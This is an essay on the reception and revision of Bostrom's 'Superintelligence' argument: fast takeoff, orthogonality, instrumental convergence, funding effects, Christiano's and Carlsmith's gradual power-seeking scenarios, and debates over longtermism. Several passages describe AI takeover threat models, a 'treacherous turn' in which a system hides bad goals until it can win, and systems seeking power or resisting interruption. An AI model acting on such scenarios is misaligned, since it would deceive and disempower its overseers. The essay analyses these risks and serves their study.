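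Giving the system a modest goal doesn't obviously help. An AI with the goal of making at least a million paperclips would still have a reason to continue past a million. If it reasons carefully, it is never completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it can always make success slightly more probable by producing a few more. Unless its designers have given it a reason to limit its impact, it loses nothing by continuing.

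### Which steps need a sudden jump

Bostrom's argument depends on the discontinuity assumption in some places but not in others.

| Step | Does it need a sudden jump? |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | No. Slow progress could also get there. |
| Fast takeoff | Yes. This is the jump itself. |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Mostly. If progress is gradual, rivals are more likely to keep up. |
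| Orthogonality | No. It is about which goals are possible, at any speed. |
| Instrumental convergence | Partly. Any capable agent has reason to survive, but one with equally strong rivals may have little reason to try to seize everything. |
| Treacherous turn | Partly. A weak system has reason to hide bad goals at any speed, but it must be strong enough to win when it stops hiding them. |
| Catastrophe by default | Mostly. Bostrom starts from the advantage of the first superintelligence. |

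If progress is gradual, a system can still have bad goals and good reasons to hide them, but it is less clear why the goals of one system would settle everything. Bostrom discussed a world with many competing machine intelligences in chapter 11, where he was concerned with wages, unemployment and the possibility that most minds would end up living at subsistence level. That could be terrible too, but it is a different disaster, and the argument of chapter 8 doesn't establish it. (Later critics of the book concentrated on this weakness.)

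### What early reviewers disputed

Early reviewers also saw the discussion of takeoff as a weak point. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2014), a July blog post, called the book more thoughtful than earlier ones but its discussion of takeoff "disappointingly philosophical". The reviewer thought Bostrom gave an "implausibly high" probability to a takeoff lasting days and had hardly checked it against the plentiful but weak evidence about how intelligence evolved and how software improves.

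Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, was more admiring. He thought Bostrom had demolished the view that people could safely ignore the subject for now. But he didn't think Bostrom had settled the question of takeoff, and he collected doubts from three other people:

- Robin Hanson still held the view he had argued in 2008. "Intelligence", he wrote, is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good modules, so there is no one place to improve it.
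- Katja Grace, a researcher who had analysed the book online, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding makes a technology improve much faster. That casts doubt on the link between effort and progress in Bostrom's fraction.
- Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, thought AI might one day hit a wall of complexity. Human intelligence might face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours but are not superintelligent.

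Bengio's doubt is the most far-reaching, since a low enough wall would prevent superintelligence, though he offered it only as an informed guess. He has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about AI. If Hanson is right, superintelligence is still possible but a single winner is unlikely. None of the three objections affects the orthogonality thesis.

Brundage also found the practical advice thin. Bostrom wanted society to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but said little about which ones or how. He wanted AI projects to cooperate, but did not explain how to get competing companies to do so. Brundage added that AI already affected billions of people, so governing it more democratically might be important whether or not superintelligence arrived.

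### Where the ethics comes in

Bostrom returns to the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* in chapter 6, in a box on humanity's "cosmic endowment", meaning everything our descendants could reach and use. In 2003 he had counted the stars in one supercluster, but here he includes every star that probes could reach before the expansion of the universe carried it away, about 2 × 10²⁰ stars if the probes travel at 99% of the speed of light.

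He then estimated how many lives those stars could support. If one star in ten has a planet that people could make habitable, and each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, there is room for about 10³⁵ lives of a century each. The number is far larger if minds can run on computers. The energy of one star could power about 10⁴⁷ computer operations a second, so all the stars could power about 10⁶⁷. A typical star shines for about 10¹⁸ seconds, which gives 10⁸⁵ operations. Simulating a hundred-year human life takes about 10²⁷ operations, so there could be at least 10⁵⁸ lives. Bostrom pictured the happiness of each life as a single teardrop of joy, and calculated that the tears could refill the oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia.

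Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ people appears in a box in a chapter about power, where it shows how much a superintelligence could control if nobody opposed it. He didn't use it as a premise in chapter 8, so a reader who doesn't care whether those people ever live can skip the box and still conclude that a superintelligence might kill everyone.

The ethics matters more in deciding what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom included any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, as he did in his 2002 paper. Someone who cares only about people already alive would agree that extinction is a catastrophe, but might not mind a future in which everyone lives comfortably and humanity never leaves the solar system.

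In chapter 14, Bostrom wrote that the best policy may depend on one's moral view. He contrasted the person-affecting view with an impersonal one, which counts everyone equally regardless of when they live and values bringing more happy people into existence. Starting from the impersonal view, he argued that superintelligence would probably be safer if it came later. He expected the danger to fall over several decades, mainly because people would have longer to work out how to control superintelligence. Waiting ten years at the present level of technology would add very little risk of other existential disasters. For similar reasons, he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably undesirable.

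A later section of the chapter, "The person-affecting perspective favors speed", considers the interests of existing people. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom had treated safety and speed as a trade-off for them. He now thought that moving faster was probably worth the added risk of catastrophe for them, because it improved their chance of living to see a superintelligence that could keep them alive indefinitely.

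He gave no figures, but a rough calculation is possible. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If a good superintelligence would save everyone alive when it arrives and a bad one would kill them all, existing people should want a year's delay only if it lowers the risk of a bad one by more than about 0.75 percentage points. From the impersonal perspective, a far smaller reduction would justify the delay.

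*Superintelligence 27*, a March 2015 post for an online reading group on the book, contains two replies. One is that people with a person-affecting view should become cautious again once they have even a modest chance of a much longer life, because they then have much more to lose. In the other, Kenzi Amodei questions whether waiting is as safe as Bostrom supposed. We see no sign of alien civilisations, so something seems to stop nearly all of them from spreading through space. It is probably not the kind of AI that Bostrom described, because an AI that colonised the galaxy would be just as visible as the aliens who built it. If the obstacle is still ahead of us, other dangers may be larger than he thought and may come before AI.

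Bostrom made a similar point about moral views in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper on whether AI developers should share their code and research. He wrote that the long-term effects might look better or worse depending on whether the aim is to benefit the present generation or to count all generations equally. (He has recently returned to the question of timing.)

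Bostrom stated the book's ethics most explicitly in its last sentence, where he called reducing existential risk and securing a good long-term future "our principal moral priority (at least from an impersonal and secular perspective)". The qualification in brackets limits the claim to people who hold that kind of view. Earlier in the same chapter, he advised people worried about superintelligence to choose methods acceptable from a wide range of moral views.

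*Superintelligence* largely made the AGI-specific case separable from Bostrom's ethics. His argument that superintelligence is dangerous doesn't rely on future generations, and people have reason to want the control problem solved whether they care about those generations or only about people now alive. But ethics does affect whether AI matters more than every other problem and whether the world should wait to build superintelligence. An advocate who wants to slow AI down purely for the sake of people now alive therefore needs an argument that Bostrom didn't provide, such as that delay would greatly reduce the risk or that superintelligence is unlikely to give people very long lives.

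### Readers and endorsements

The book sold unusually well for its subject. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, announced that the book had reached the top 25 nonfiction e-books on the *New York Times* bestseller list. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, it ranked 17th on the newspaper's list of science books for August 2014.

The University of Oxford gave later figures in *AI*, a case study for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, which assesses research at British universities and helps decide their funding. Oxford wrote the case study to show that its research had made a difference, so the university had no reason to mention other causes. *AI* reported that the book had sold over 250,000 copies, been translated into 31 languages and reached more than seven million people. The last figure seems to come mostly from views of Bostrom's TED talk, which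 had 4.8 million on TED's own site and 2.2 million on YouTube. Some people will have watched the talk twice, and many viewers presumably never read the book.

The endorsements probably mattered more. Elon Musk wrote that the book was worth reading and that "We need to be super careful with AI." He made headlines in August 2014 by saying that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates also recommended the book. Ough adds that Sam Altman, who had just taken over the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and later co-founded OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the topic. In October 2015, Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies.

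The readers Oxford quotes mention the danger but not people not yet born. One came to believe that AI could lead to the "possibly extermination of humanity". Another wanted to change fields and work on the control problem. Oxford chose these quotations, so they may not be typical, but they show that some people took up Bostrom's warning without repeating his calculations about the future.

### The Puerto Rico conference and Musk's grants

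In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit group concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The institute's *AI conference* (2015) describes a meeting of AI builders from universities and industry with experts in economics, law and ethics. The organisers wanted to find research that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. They excluded journalists and barred participants from sharing each other's remarks without permission. *Slides online from The Future of AI* reports that Musk attended, along with all three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before.

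An open letter followed. In Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*|

The director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk describes the letter as a call for "robust and beneficial" AI, signed by leaders of the field as well as legal, economic and risk experts. People could sign it without holding a view about future generations. He also names Jaan Tallinn, a donor with ties to both organisations, as a funder of the conference.

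Bostrom's institute was directly involved, since the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) lists one of its researchers as an organiser and as an author of the technical agenda. The book's role is harder to judge. In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanked Musk, Tallinn, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind for extensive discussions. They were discussing superintelligence with him before the book came out, so it can't have introduced them to the subject.

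Musk then gave $10 million for AI safety research. Brundage notes that $1.5 million of this was for a centre led by Bostrom, and Ough calls the donation the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. Some research over the next few years took up problems from the book. In 2016, for example, Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published a paper on how people can safely interrupt agents, which is a problem if the agents have reason to preserve themselves. Brundage joined the institute in July 2016, a year after his review, according to the University of Oxford's staff list.

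### Open Philanthropy changes its mind

Holden Karnofsky, who had declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012, was by then running Open Philanthropy. Its 2015 report on AI as a possible philanthropic cause recommended Bostrom's book. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky explained how his view of AI risk had changed.

He had been most puzzled that few people with relevant expertise seemed worried about giving AI the right goals. He had guessed that the experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and weren't bothering to explain them. One likely reason, he thought, was the difference between tools and agents, which he had pressed in 2012. He changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers, saw how they and others received *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from Puerto Rico. It no longer seemed to him that there was a good rebuttal.

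The University of Oxford fairly says that he named the book as one reason he was convinced. But in the post on Open Philanthropy's site he mentions the book's reception, which is slightly different from being persuaded by its argument. The book gave experts a specific argument to refute, and he learned from the fact that they didn't.

Open Philanthropy committed about $115 million to reducing risks from advanced AI between 2015 and 2020, more than eleven times Musk's gift. In a 2020 statement for Oxford's case study, a programme officer said that Bostrom's work on astronomical waste had been an important factor in the funder's early interest in the long-run future. By then, half of its funding went to that area. Bostrom's largest documented effect on funding therefore came partly through a moral argument that the book's readers did not have to accept.

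### The book or deep learning?

AI was improving quickly at the time. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, had begun to produce striking results in the early 2010s. An article on the news site Pressenza attributed the sudden attention to AI risk to this progress. Systems had already passed milestones that experts had thought were decades away just five years earlier, and most AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060.

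According to Ough, the same advances in machine learning had turned Bostrom's institute towards AI, so they helped to produce the book. *Superintelligence* therefore does not account for the whole difference between the years before and after 2014.

On the other hand, progress alone didn't determine who would be persuaded. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* gave a similar warning to a general audience in 2013, without anything like the same documented effect on funders. Bostrom's book was more rigorous and had Oxford behind it, which probably mattered to people like Karnofsky who were waiting for experts to take a position. (A year is also a long time when a field is moving that fast, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

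Public concern would very likely have grown even without *Superintelligence* once people could use powerful AI systems themselves. The early funding for safety research is easier to credit partly to Bostrom, because Musk and Open Philanthropy were providing it years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Without the book, much of that research might have started later.

The book also influenced many people's idea of the danger. Bostrom mostly described a single system that rapidly improves itself and pursues a final goal its programmers specified. Deep learning systems, however, acquire their behaviour through training, and their developers can't simply write a goal into them. Advocates who had learned the argument from *Superintelligence* soon had to decide how much of it applied to deep learning systems.

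## How the argument was revised between 2015 and 2021

In the years after *Superintelligence*, many people who worked on AI risk came to doubt its central scenario, in which one system suddenly pulls far ahead and takes over. They generally still thought AI was dangerous, but for other reasons. Over the same period, philosophers at Oxford developed the ethical case for protecting future generations into a thesis that they argued followed from many different moral views.

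### What later arguments left out

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, compared the newer arguments with Bostrom's. In his reading of *Superintelligence*, the danger comes from the alignment problem, AI capability jumps suddenly, and an existential catastrophe is therefore likely. Without the jump, catastrophe is less likely, partly because people can work on alignment by trial and error and will probably catch weak systems trying to deceive them before strong ones succeed.

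Katja Grace, who had analysed Bostrom's book online, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, dropped the discontinuity assumption but still thought the danger came from AI with the wrong goals. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019) summarises Christiano's scenario, in which companies build AGI by extending existing methods, without any breakthrough in understanding intelligence. Soon after these systems reach human level, or even before, they become the main economic actors, controlling the most important companies, earning most of the money and having so much political influence that people can't agree on limits to their use. A company or country that slows down to align its systems more carefully loses out to those that don't. Eventually the systems' decisions become too complicated for people to judge, so people can no longer correct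 the systems, and AIs that don't prioritise human values end up with most of the resources in the far future.

Christiano's scenario requires only that AIs become much more capable than people, which could happen over many years. It does not require the best AI to be much more capable than the next best, as Bostrom's does.

If it opens slowly, though, people should have time to notice and do something. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, makes this point in an interview for 80,000 Hours by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. If very advanced systems were already at work throughout the economy, he reasons, their basic safety problems should have caused smaller failures first. He compares this to climate change, which would be much harder to deal with if we simply woke up one day to a different climate. (He admits that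 people aren't dealing with climate change very well either.)

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives two reasons why early failures might not be enough of a warning. Making a system safe may cost money or make it less capable, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage. And a system with long-term goals may behave well for years after its release, until it has more to gain from seizing power than it risks by getting caught. Gradual progress probably makes the problem easier, but how much depends on how people respond to the failures they see.

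### Misuse, war and competition

Other arguments had nothing to do with the alignment problem. Ngo notes that even an AI that always did what its owners intended could help them invent terrible weapons or maintain a dictatorship whose automated surveillance and enforcement nobody could overcome. A bug in an enormous project, such as an attempt to engineer the climate, could also be catastrophic. Adamczewski adds that AI might make war between great powers more likely. He also considers the danger that competition could gradually squeeze out the things people value.

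| Argument | Does the danger come from the alignment problem? | Does it need a sudden jump? | Is the result existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Christiano's and Grace's gradual scenarios | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Misuse, war and competition | No | No | Rarely |

The arguments in the last row rely on fewer assumptions about future AI, and most people already believe that dictators and armies misuse technology. But many of the same points apply to any powerful technology, and the arguments were much less detailed than Bostrom's.

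Several of the newer arguments were easier to combine with ordinary moral views than with longtermism. A strong longtermist would consider a war that killed a hundred million people far less important than extinction if the war left the long-term future unchanged.

### Ngo's six arguments

In January 2019 Richard Ngo went to a conference on beneficial AGI organised by the Future of Life Institute. The variety of reasons that people there gave for working on AI safety surprised him. He had thought of the arguments he knew as parts of one idea, but he now counted at least six, each of which someone could accept without the others:

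- **Maximisers.** A superintelligence will behave as if it is maximising something. Nobody can write down exactly what people value, and maximising anything else leads it to seize control. This is roughly Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's argument.
- **Target loading.** Even if we knew exactly what we wanted an AI to do, we don't know how to make one that tries to do it. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, and people ended up wanting many other things.
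- **Prosaic alignment.** This is Christiano's scenario, in which AI built with ordinary methods gradually takes over the economy.
- **Human safety.** No person could be trusted with absolute power for very long, so an AI that faithfully carries out someone's values could still produce a bad future.
- **Misuse and vulnerabilities.** People use AI to do harm, or it fails by accident in something important.
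- **Large impacts.** AGI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, so it's worth trying to influence how that goes. In a stronger version, people become the second most intelligent species and lose control of their future by default.

Ngo admits the categories overlap and doesn't endorse all six. He also thinks the number of arguments is weak evidence against their quality, because people in a field who keep their conclusion but change their reasons may have wanted the conclusion from the start.

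He offers a comparison for the other side, which he credits to Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, a person could have worried about deliberate use, accidental detonation, political instability, or a far larger chain reaction than anyone expected. Anyone with any of these worries would have been right to be concerned. But some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared a reaction that would burn off the oceans, and that didn't happen. A field can be right to be concerned even if some of its members are concerned about the wrong thing. Identifying the right concern still matters, because preventing accidents requires different work from preventing wars.

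### Garfinkel's critique

Garfinkel found Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments quite convincing when he first read them. By the time of his interview with Lempel and colleagues, he thought they relied too much on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments. He also saw no clear reason to expect one system to leap ahead. AI had been learning to do human tasks a few at a time. If that continued, the first system able to do everything a person can would appear in a world already full of systems that were better than people at most things.

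He objected to the argument that AI will probably have dangerous goals because most possible goals are dangerous. If an aeroplane has ten windows that can each be open or closed, only one of the 1,024 possible arrangements has them all closed, but that doesn't mean engineers will build planes with open windows. The outcome depends on whether the process that produces the plane, or the AI, tends to produce the safe version.

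This is a good reason not to count possible goals, but it is less reassuring about machine learning. An engineer can look at a window, whereas Carlsmith points out that developers search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour without directly controlling or understanding those systems' goals.

Garfinkel also doubted that human preferences would be too complicated for AI to learn. Machine learning systems had already learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can write down precise rules for doing either. Language models have since strengthened his point. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, observes that they were trained on a vast amount of human writing, much of it about people judging what other people do. He thinks the remaining difficulty is making the models care about what they have learned, which Garfinkel's examples do little to address.

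Garfinkel was not satisfied with the newer arguments either. He found some of them plausible, but many consisted of little more than a couple of recent blog posts. He said he wouldn't have been comfortable advocating millions of dollars in funding or large numbers of career changes if the whole case had rested on those. He still wanted the field to grow because nobody had a certain way of improving the long-term future, AI work could at least plausibly help, and very few people were doing it.

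### Retreat or change of emphasis?

Soon after the interview came out, Garfinkel answered questions on the EA Forum in the thread *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. He described "a real shift in average views" over the previous three years. He remembered when many longtermists in the EA movement thought AGI would probably arrive soon and suddenly. It had been an open question whether students should start doctorates in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they finished. By 2020, fewer people expected a sudden jump, people worried about AI for more varied reasons, and working on a range of longtermist causes had become more popular.

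Garfinkel didn't think new evidence could explain all of this. Many arguments for gradual progress could have been made ten years earlier, and some had been. Machine learning had also largely overtaken older approaches to AI before Bostrom published his book. He suspected that people had deferred to each other too much and been too slow to criticise the original arguments.

Another participant in the thread, however, remembered people at important organisations already saying in summer 2017 that something else had replaced Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's model. This participant thought that few individuals had changed their minds since then, but that younger researchers who mostly agreed with Christiano had joined the field. Christiano himself might have had the same concerns for years before he explained them in public. No survey of the field settles which account is right, and both could be partly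 true.

Carlsmith responds to the claim that the arguments had shifted. He sees some change, but says the basic idea has stayed the same for him and various others he knows. The idea is that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their goals were bad, they might have reason to take power from people. He doesn't regard a sudden jump as essential to the idea.

Older writing partly supports him. Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would favour dangerous AI, and Bostrom's 2002 paper described a small group using the first superintelligence to impose its values on everyone. These ideas were marginal at first and later became more central to the discussion. But people who no longer expected one system to get far ahead still had to find a new argument for Bostrom's 2014 conclusion or accept a weaker conclusion.

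### Strong longtermism grows more ambitious

Meanwhile, the ethical claims became more ambitious. Bostrom had called existential risk our main moral priority only from an "impersonal" point of view, but Greaves and MacAskill tried to show that strong longtermism holds under a much wider range of moral views.

Their argument starts with a comparison. Suppose a society has some money to spend. Work out the most good it could expect to do in the near future, and then the most it could expect to do in the far future without doing net harm in the near one. If the far-future benefit is many times larger, the best ways to spend the money will be ones that are about as good as possible for the far future. They defend this for large decisions about charity, public spending and careers. (The abstract of their 2019 version had claimed something similar for "a wide class of decision situations", so the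 thesis became more cautious in that respect.)

The AI example is particularly important to Greaves and MacAskill's reply to person-affecting views, on which extinction may not be bad for the people who would have lived later, because they never exist. An AI takeover differs from extinction, they argue, because a superintelligence might go on to fill the galaxy with other AIs. If those minds matter morally, a huge population will exist whatever we do, and we can try to make its lives better without believing that creating happy people is good. The same answer works for someone who thinks the future will be bad overall.

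This reply requires AIs to have morally important lives, and it won't persuade anyone who gives moral weight only to people already alive. It also makes the philosophical argument depend partly on a forecast about AI. If superintelligence is impossible, the case for strong longtermism is much weaker for people with person-affecting views.

Greaves and MacAskill also consider people who think morality is about more than producing good outcomes. They argue that when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral rule would be broken, one ought to choose an option close to the best. *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* disputes how widely this argument applies. On anti-aggregative views, tiny benefits to a vast number of people can't always outweigh a large benefit to a few. The paper argues that longtermists would do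 better to reject such views than to adapt their own. Greaves and MacAskill point out that one person's vote hardly benefits any other citizen, yet many people think we ought to vote. They concede that nobody has to vote if it means giving up the chance to save identified lives.

It is almost essential to the argument that a life should not count for less just because it comes later. At a discount of 1% a year, someone living a thousand years from now would count about one twenty-thousandth as much as someone alive today, and the argument would fail. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting.

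Small probabilities are a more serious problem for the argument. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. People take smaller chances seriously, for example by wearing helmets to reduce the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. But a donor who gives $10,000 towards that billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill still tentatively accept the argument in that case.

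### AI in *The Precipice*

Toby Ord presented the case to general readers in *The Precipice*, published in March 2020. He argues that humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself without becoming correspondingly wise, and that this dangerous period can't last long because either we reduce the risks or one of them eventually destroys us.

In an interview that month, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*). He estimated the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30 and from natural pandemics at about one in 10,000, so AI accounted for more than half of his total. He explained the AI figure as a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity then loses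 control of its future.

Ord had firmer evidence about natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about two in a billion. The true natural risk must therefore be far lower than 1% per century. There is no such record for superintelligence, so the 20% is Ord's judgement.

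*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his figures are meant to give the right order of magnitude. *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that the figures for AI and engineered pandemics are wrong even by that standard, and that without those two large risks our own time no longer looks like a uniquely dangerous "precipice".

The book ranked AI first but presented it alongside nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, as one of several threats to humanity's long-term potential. In 2022, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* made the ethical case to an even wider public.

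Ord's account of AI was fairly traditional. Nearly four years later, he said his book had focused on Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenario, which didn't directly apply to language models because they are not inherently agents. He expected people to build powerful agents out of them, as they since have. Wiblin reports that in an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord thought AI improving itself probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. Like Ord's book, Greaves and MacAskill used a scenario of rapid self-improvement. Two of the most ambitious statements of effective-altruist ethics thus kept the version of the AI argument that Christiano, Garfinkel and others were revising.

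### Carlsmith multiplies the premises

Joseph Carlsmith's April 2021 report for Open Philanthropy is probably the clearest example of the revised argument. He paid less attention than earlier writers to sudden jumps, self-improvement and a single dominant system. In 2012 Karnofsky had complained that the Singularity Institute's scenario required too many claims to be true at once. Carlsmith wrote out six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the ones before it were true.

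| By 2070 | Probability, given the claims above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands the value of power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
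| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result, about 5%, depends on every number in the middle column. If the third were 80%, the result would double. Carlsmith got results from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values throughout, and said his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without changing the figures for the individual claims.

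Multiplying probabilities like this can mislead, because people are reluctant to call any one claim nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the answer. As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He had chosen those numbers after getting used to the longer version, so the agreement isn't very strong evidence. He also worried that most people he talked to about AI were already concerned about it.

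Only the sixth of Carlsmith's claims is directly about ethics, and leaving it out raises his estimate from 5.1% to 5.4%. He borrowed his definition of existential catastrophe from Ord but invited readers to use their own. Someone might reject the sixth claim because they expect AIs to converge on good values or to live happy lives of their own. Carlsmith took the second possibility seriously and thought people might one day be right to share power with AIs, but he wanted them to choose that deliberately. None of the other five claims depends on caring about people in the distant future. He chose 2070 as the end date partly because many readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether he was right.

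The argument doesn't establish that AI should come before other causes. Carlsmith left out what could be done about the risk and how that work would compare with work on other causes. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes. On that assumption, if the risk is 5% and every catastrophe would kill everyone, $100 would save about 0.4 lives among people now living, sixteen times as many as the same amount spent on bednets. But the catastrophe Carlsmith describes is a permanent loss of human power, which people might survive.

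By 2021 an advocate could make a detailed case for worrying about AI that relied on hardly any unusual ethics. But advocates had not yet generally moved away from longtermism. In the same few years, strong longtermism became a more ambitious moral thesis and the claims about AI became more varied, so the case as a whole had not steadily narrowed. The two projects also shared people. Carlsmith, for instance, thanked Nick Beckstead, whose thesis had argued for the overwhelming importance of the far future, for guidance and support throughout his investigation.

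## The case for arguing from AGI alone

In 2022 three people inside effective altruism argued that its members should stop introducing AI risk through moral philosophy. Neel Nanda, who had just joined the AI company Anthropic, did so in February. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, followed in April with *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. Claire Zabel's *EA and Longtermism* (2023) began as a memo for a retreat that July. Zabel led the team at Open Philanthropy that tried to bring more people into the longtermist part of the movement, so she was questioning a method of recruitment that was part of her own job. (She was giving a personal view, not the funder's.)

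Their proposals were fairly moderate. Nanda was writing about introductory talks and courses, and still wanted the people who stayed to learn how to compare causes. Alexander thought philosophers who really were longtermists should say so. Zabel suggested moving a medium-sized part of the recruiting effort for a few years while keeping the route through effective altruism strong.

### A danger within the listener's lifetime

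Alexander's argument rested mainly on how soon transformative AI might arrive, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated a 10% chance of it by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that is about right, Alexander wrote, AI with the wrong goals might kill "you and everyone you know", at least if you are under 50. Yet effective altruists often began by asking people whether they should care about their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as about themselves. He thought this was an inefficient way to warn people that they might die themselves.

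The name "longtermism" makes the confusion worse. Alexander pointed out that the typical pandemic project with longtermist funding was meant to prevent pandemics in the next 10 to 30 years. Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) is largely a reply to Alexander, but Lifland, a forecaster, agreed with him about the name. Most longtermists want to prevent a catastrophe that may be 10 or 20 years away, and they care about it so much because its effects would last. But people who hear "longtermism" imagine convoluted schemes to influence events a century from now.

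This reason depends on the forecast, as Zabel acknowledged. A decade earlier, she wrote, existential risks had seemed less likely to arrive soon or at all, so people probably did need effective altruism or longtermism to prioritize them. Since 2012, she wrote, AI systems had become much better, and more credible people had explained the danger. Covid had made engineered pandemics more believable and shown that respected institutions could handle a disaster badly. ChatGPT came out after she wrote the memo, and when she published it in 2023, she added that the progress in AI now seemed to her more important than all the other changes.

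The same reasoning could one day favour arguing from effective-altruist ethics. MacAskill warned in his reply to Alexander that if AI progress slowed sharply, people who had joined because they expected to die soon would have less reason to stay.

### Premises that many listeners reject

Nanda argued that the case for a strange conclusion should rest on as few premises as possible, because a newcomer may reject any one of them. If an advocate asks for equal concern for people who may live in a million years, the listener can reject the whole case over a claim it didn't need.

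Alexander added that the philosophical version makes its supporters look cold. Someone who ranks people not yet born above people suffering today invites an obvious attack, and has to answer it before the conversation gets to AI.

Zabel worried more about people who wouldn't attack effective altruism but might nod along to a talk on it and then do something else with their lives, because they found it too utilitarian or too abstract. She described its outlook as using "reasoning and math and evidence" to help others as much as possible, perhaps including beings one feels nothing for. Longtermism is even more demanding, since it concerns beings who are far in the future and may be nothing like us. Her much simpler alternative was that you and the people you love might die because a small group of people are doing reckless things with technology, and it is good to try to stop that. She noted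 that many of the most popular stories are about saving the world, so the public hardly needs to be taught that this is admirable.

She also proposed a way to check whether the existing approach was just a habit. She imagined her colleagues waking up in 2022 with no memory of how they had got there, then seeing the evidence that existential risks might be close. She doubted that they would invent effective altruism and longtermism as the best way to get others to help. She thought they overvalued that route partly because they and their friends had taken it, and because people who were good at philosophy had gained status from it.

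Some of her reasons were about fairness to recruits. She found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up working on one or two particular problems. Some recruits were disappointed when a movement that had seemed to be about being a good person turned out to be rather elite and far from its roots. Members who worked on poverty or animal welfare also complained that attention to existential risk was hurting their reputations and taking over shared events.

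Zabel herself provided the best evidence against her case for a new approach. A surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through effective altruism, and in 2022 she knew relatively few who had come because of existential risk alone. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because most of the recruiting effort had gone into effective altruism and few people had had the chance to arrive any other way. Still, it was based on actual career changes rather than the hypothetical ones in her case.

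People who take the danger seriously without considering future generations may still need to consider them to rank it above other causes. Lifland's post records a 2022 Twitter exchange about this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked why the danger of AI killing all of us wasn't a powerful enough reason without "halfway lumping other things in". Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered that it depends on the comparison. A nuclear war might kill one or two billion people, and extinction would kill eight billion. Extinction is therefore four to eight times worse if only the living count, and enormously worse if future people count too.

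In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that he was convinced people should work on AI risk, mostly because he thought it was very large and very neglected. He thought it would be worth focusing on even with modest estimates of how many people it might affect. He was less sure about very small risks.

### Getting to the real disagreement

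Finally, Alexander argued that a simpler case produces better arguments. An advocate who starts with future generations will be asked how anyone can know what their actions will do to the year 30,000. Starting with the danger instead focuses the argument on whether there is really a high chance that we will all die soon, which is the question that most needs clearing up.

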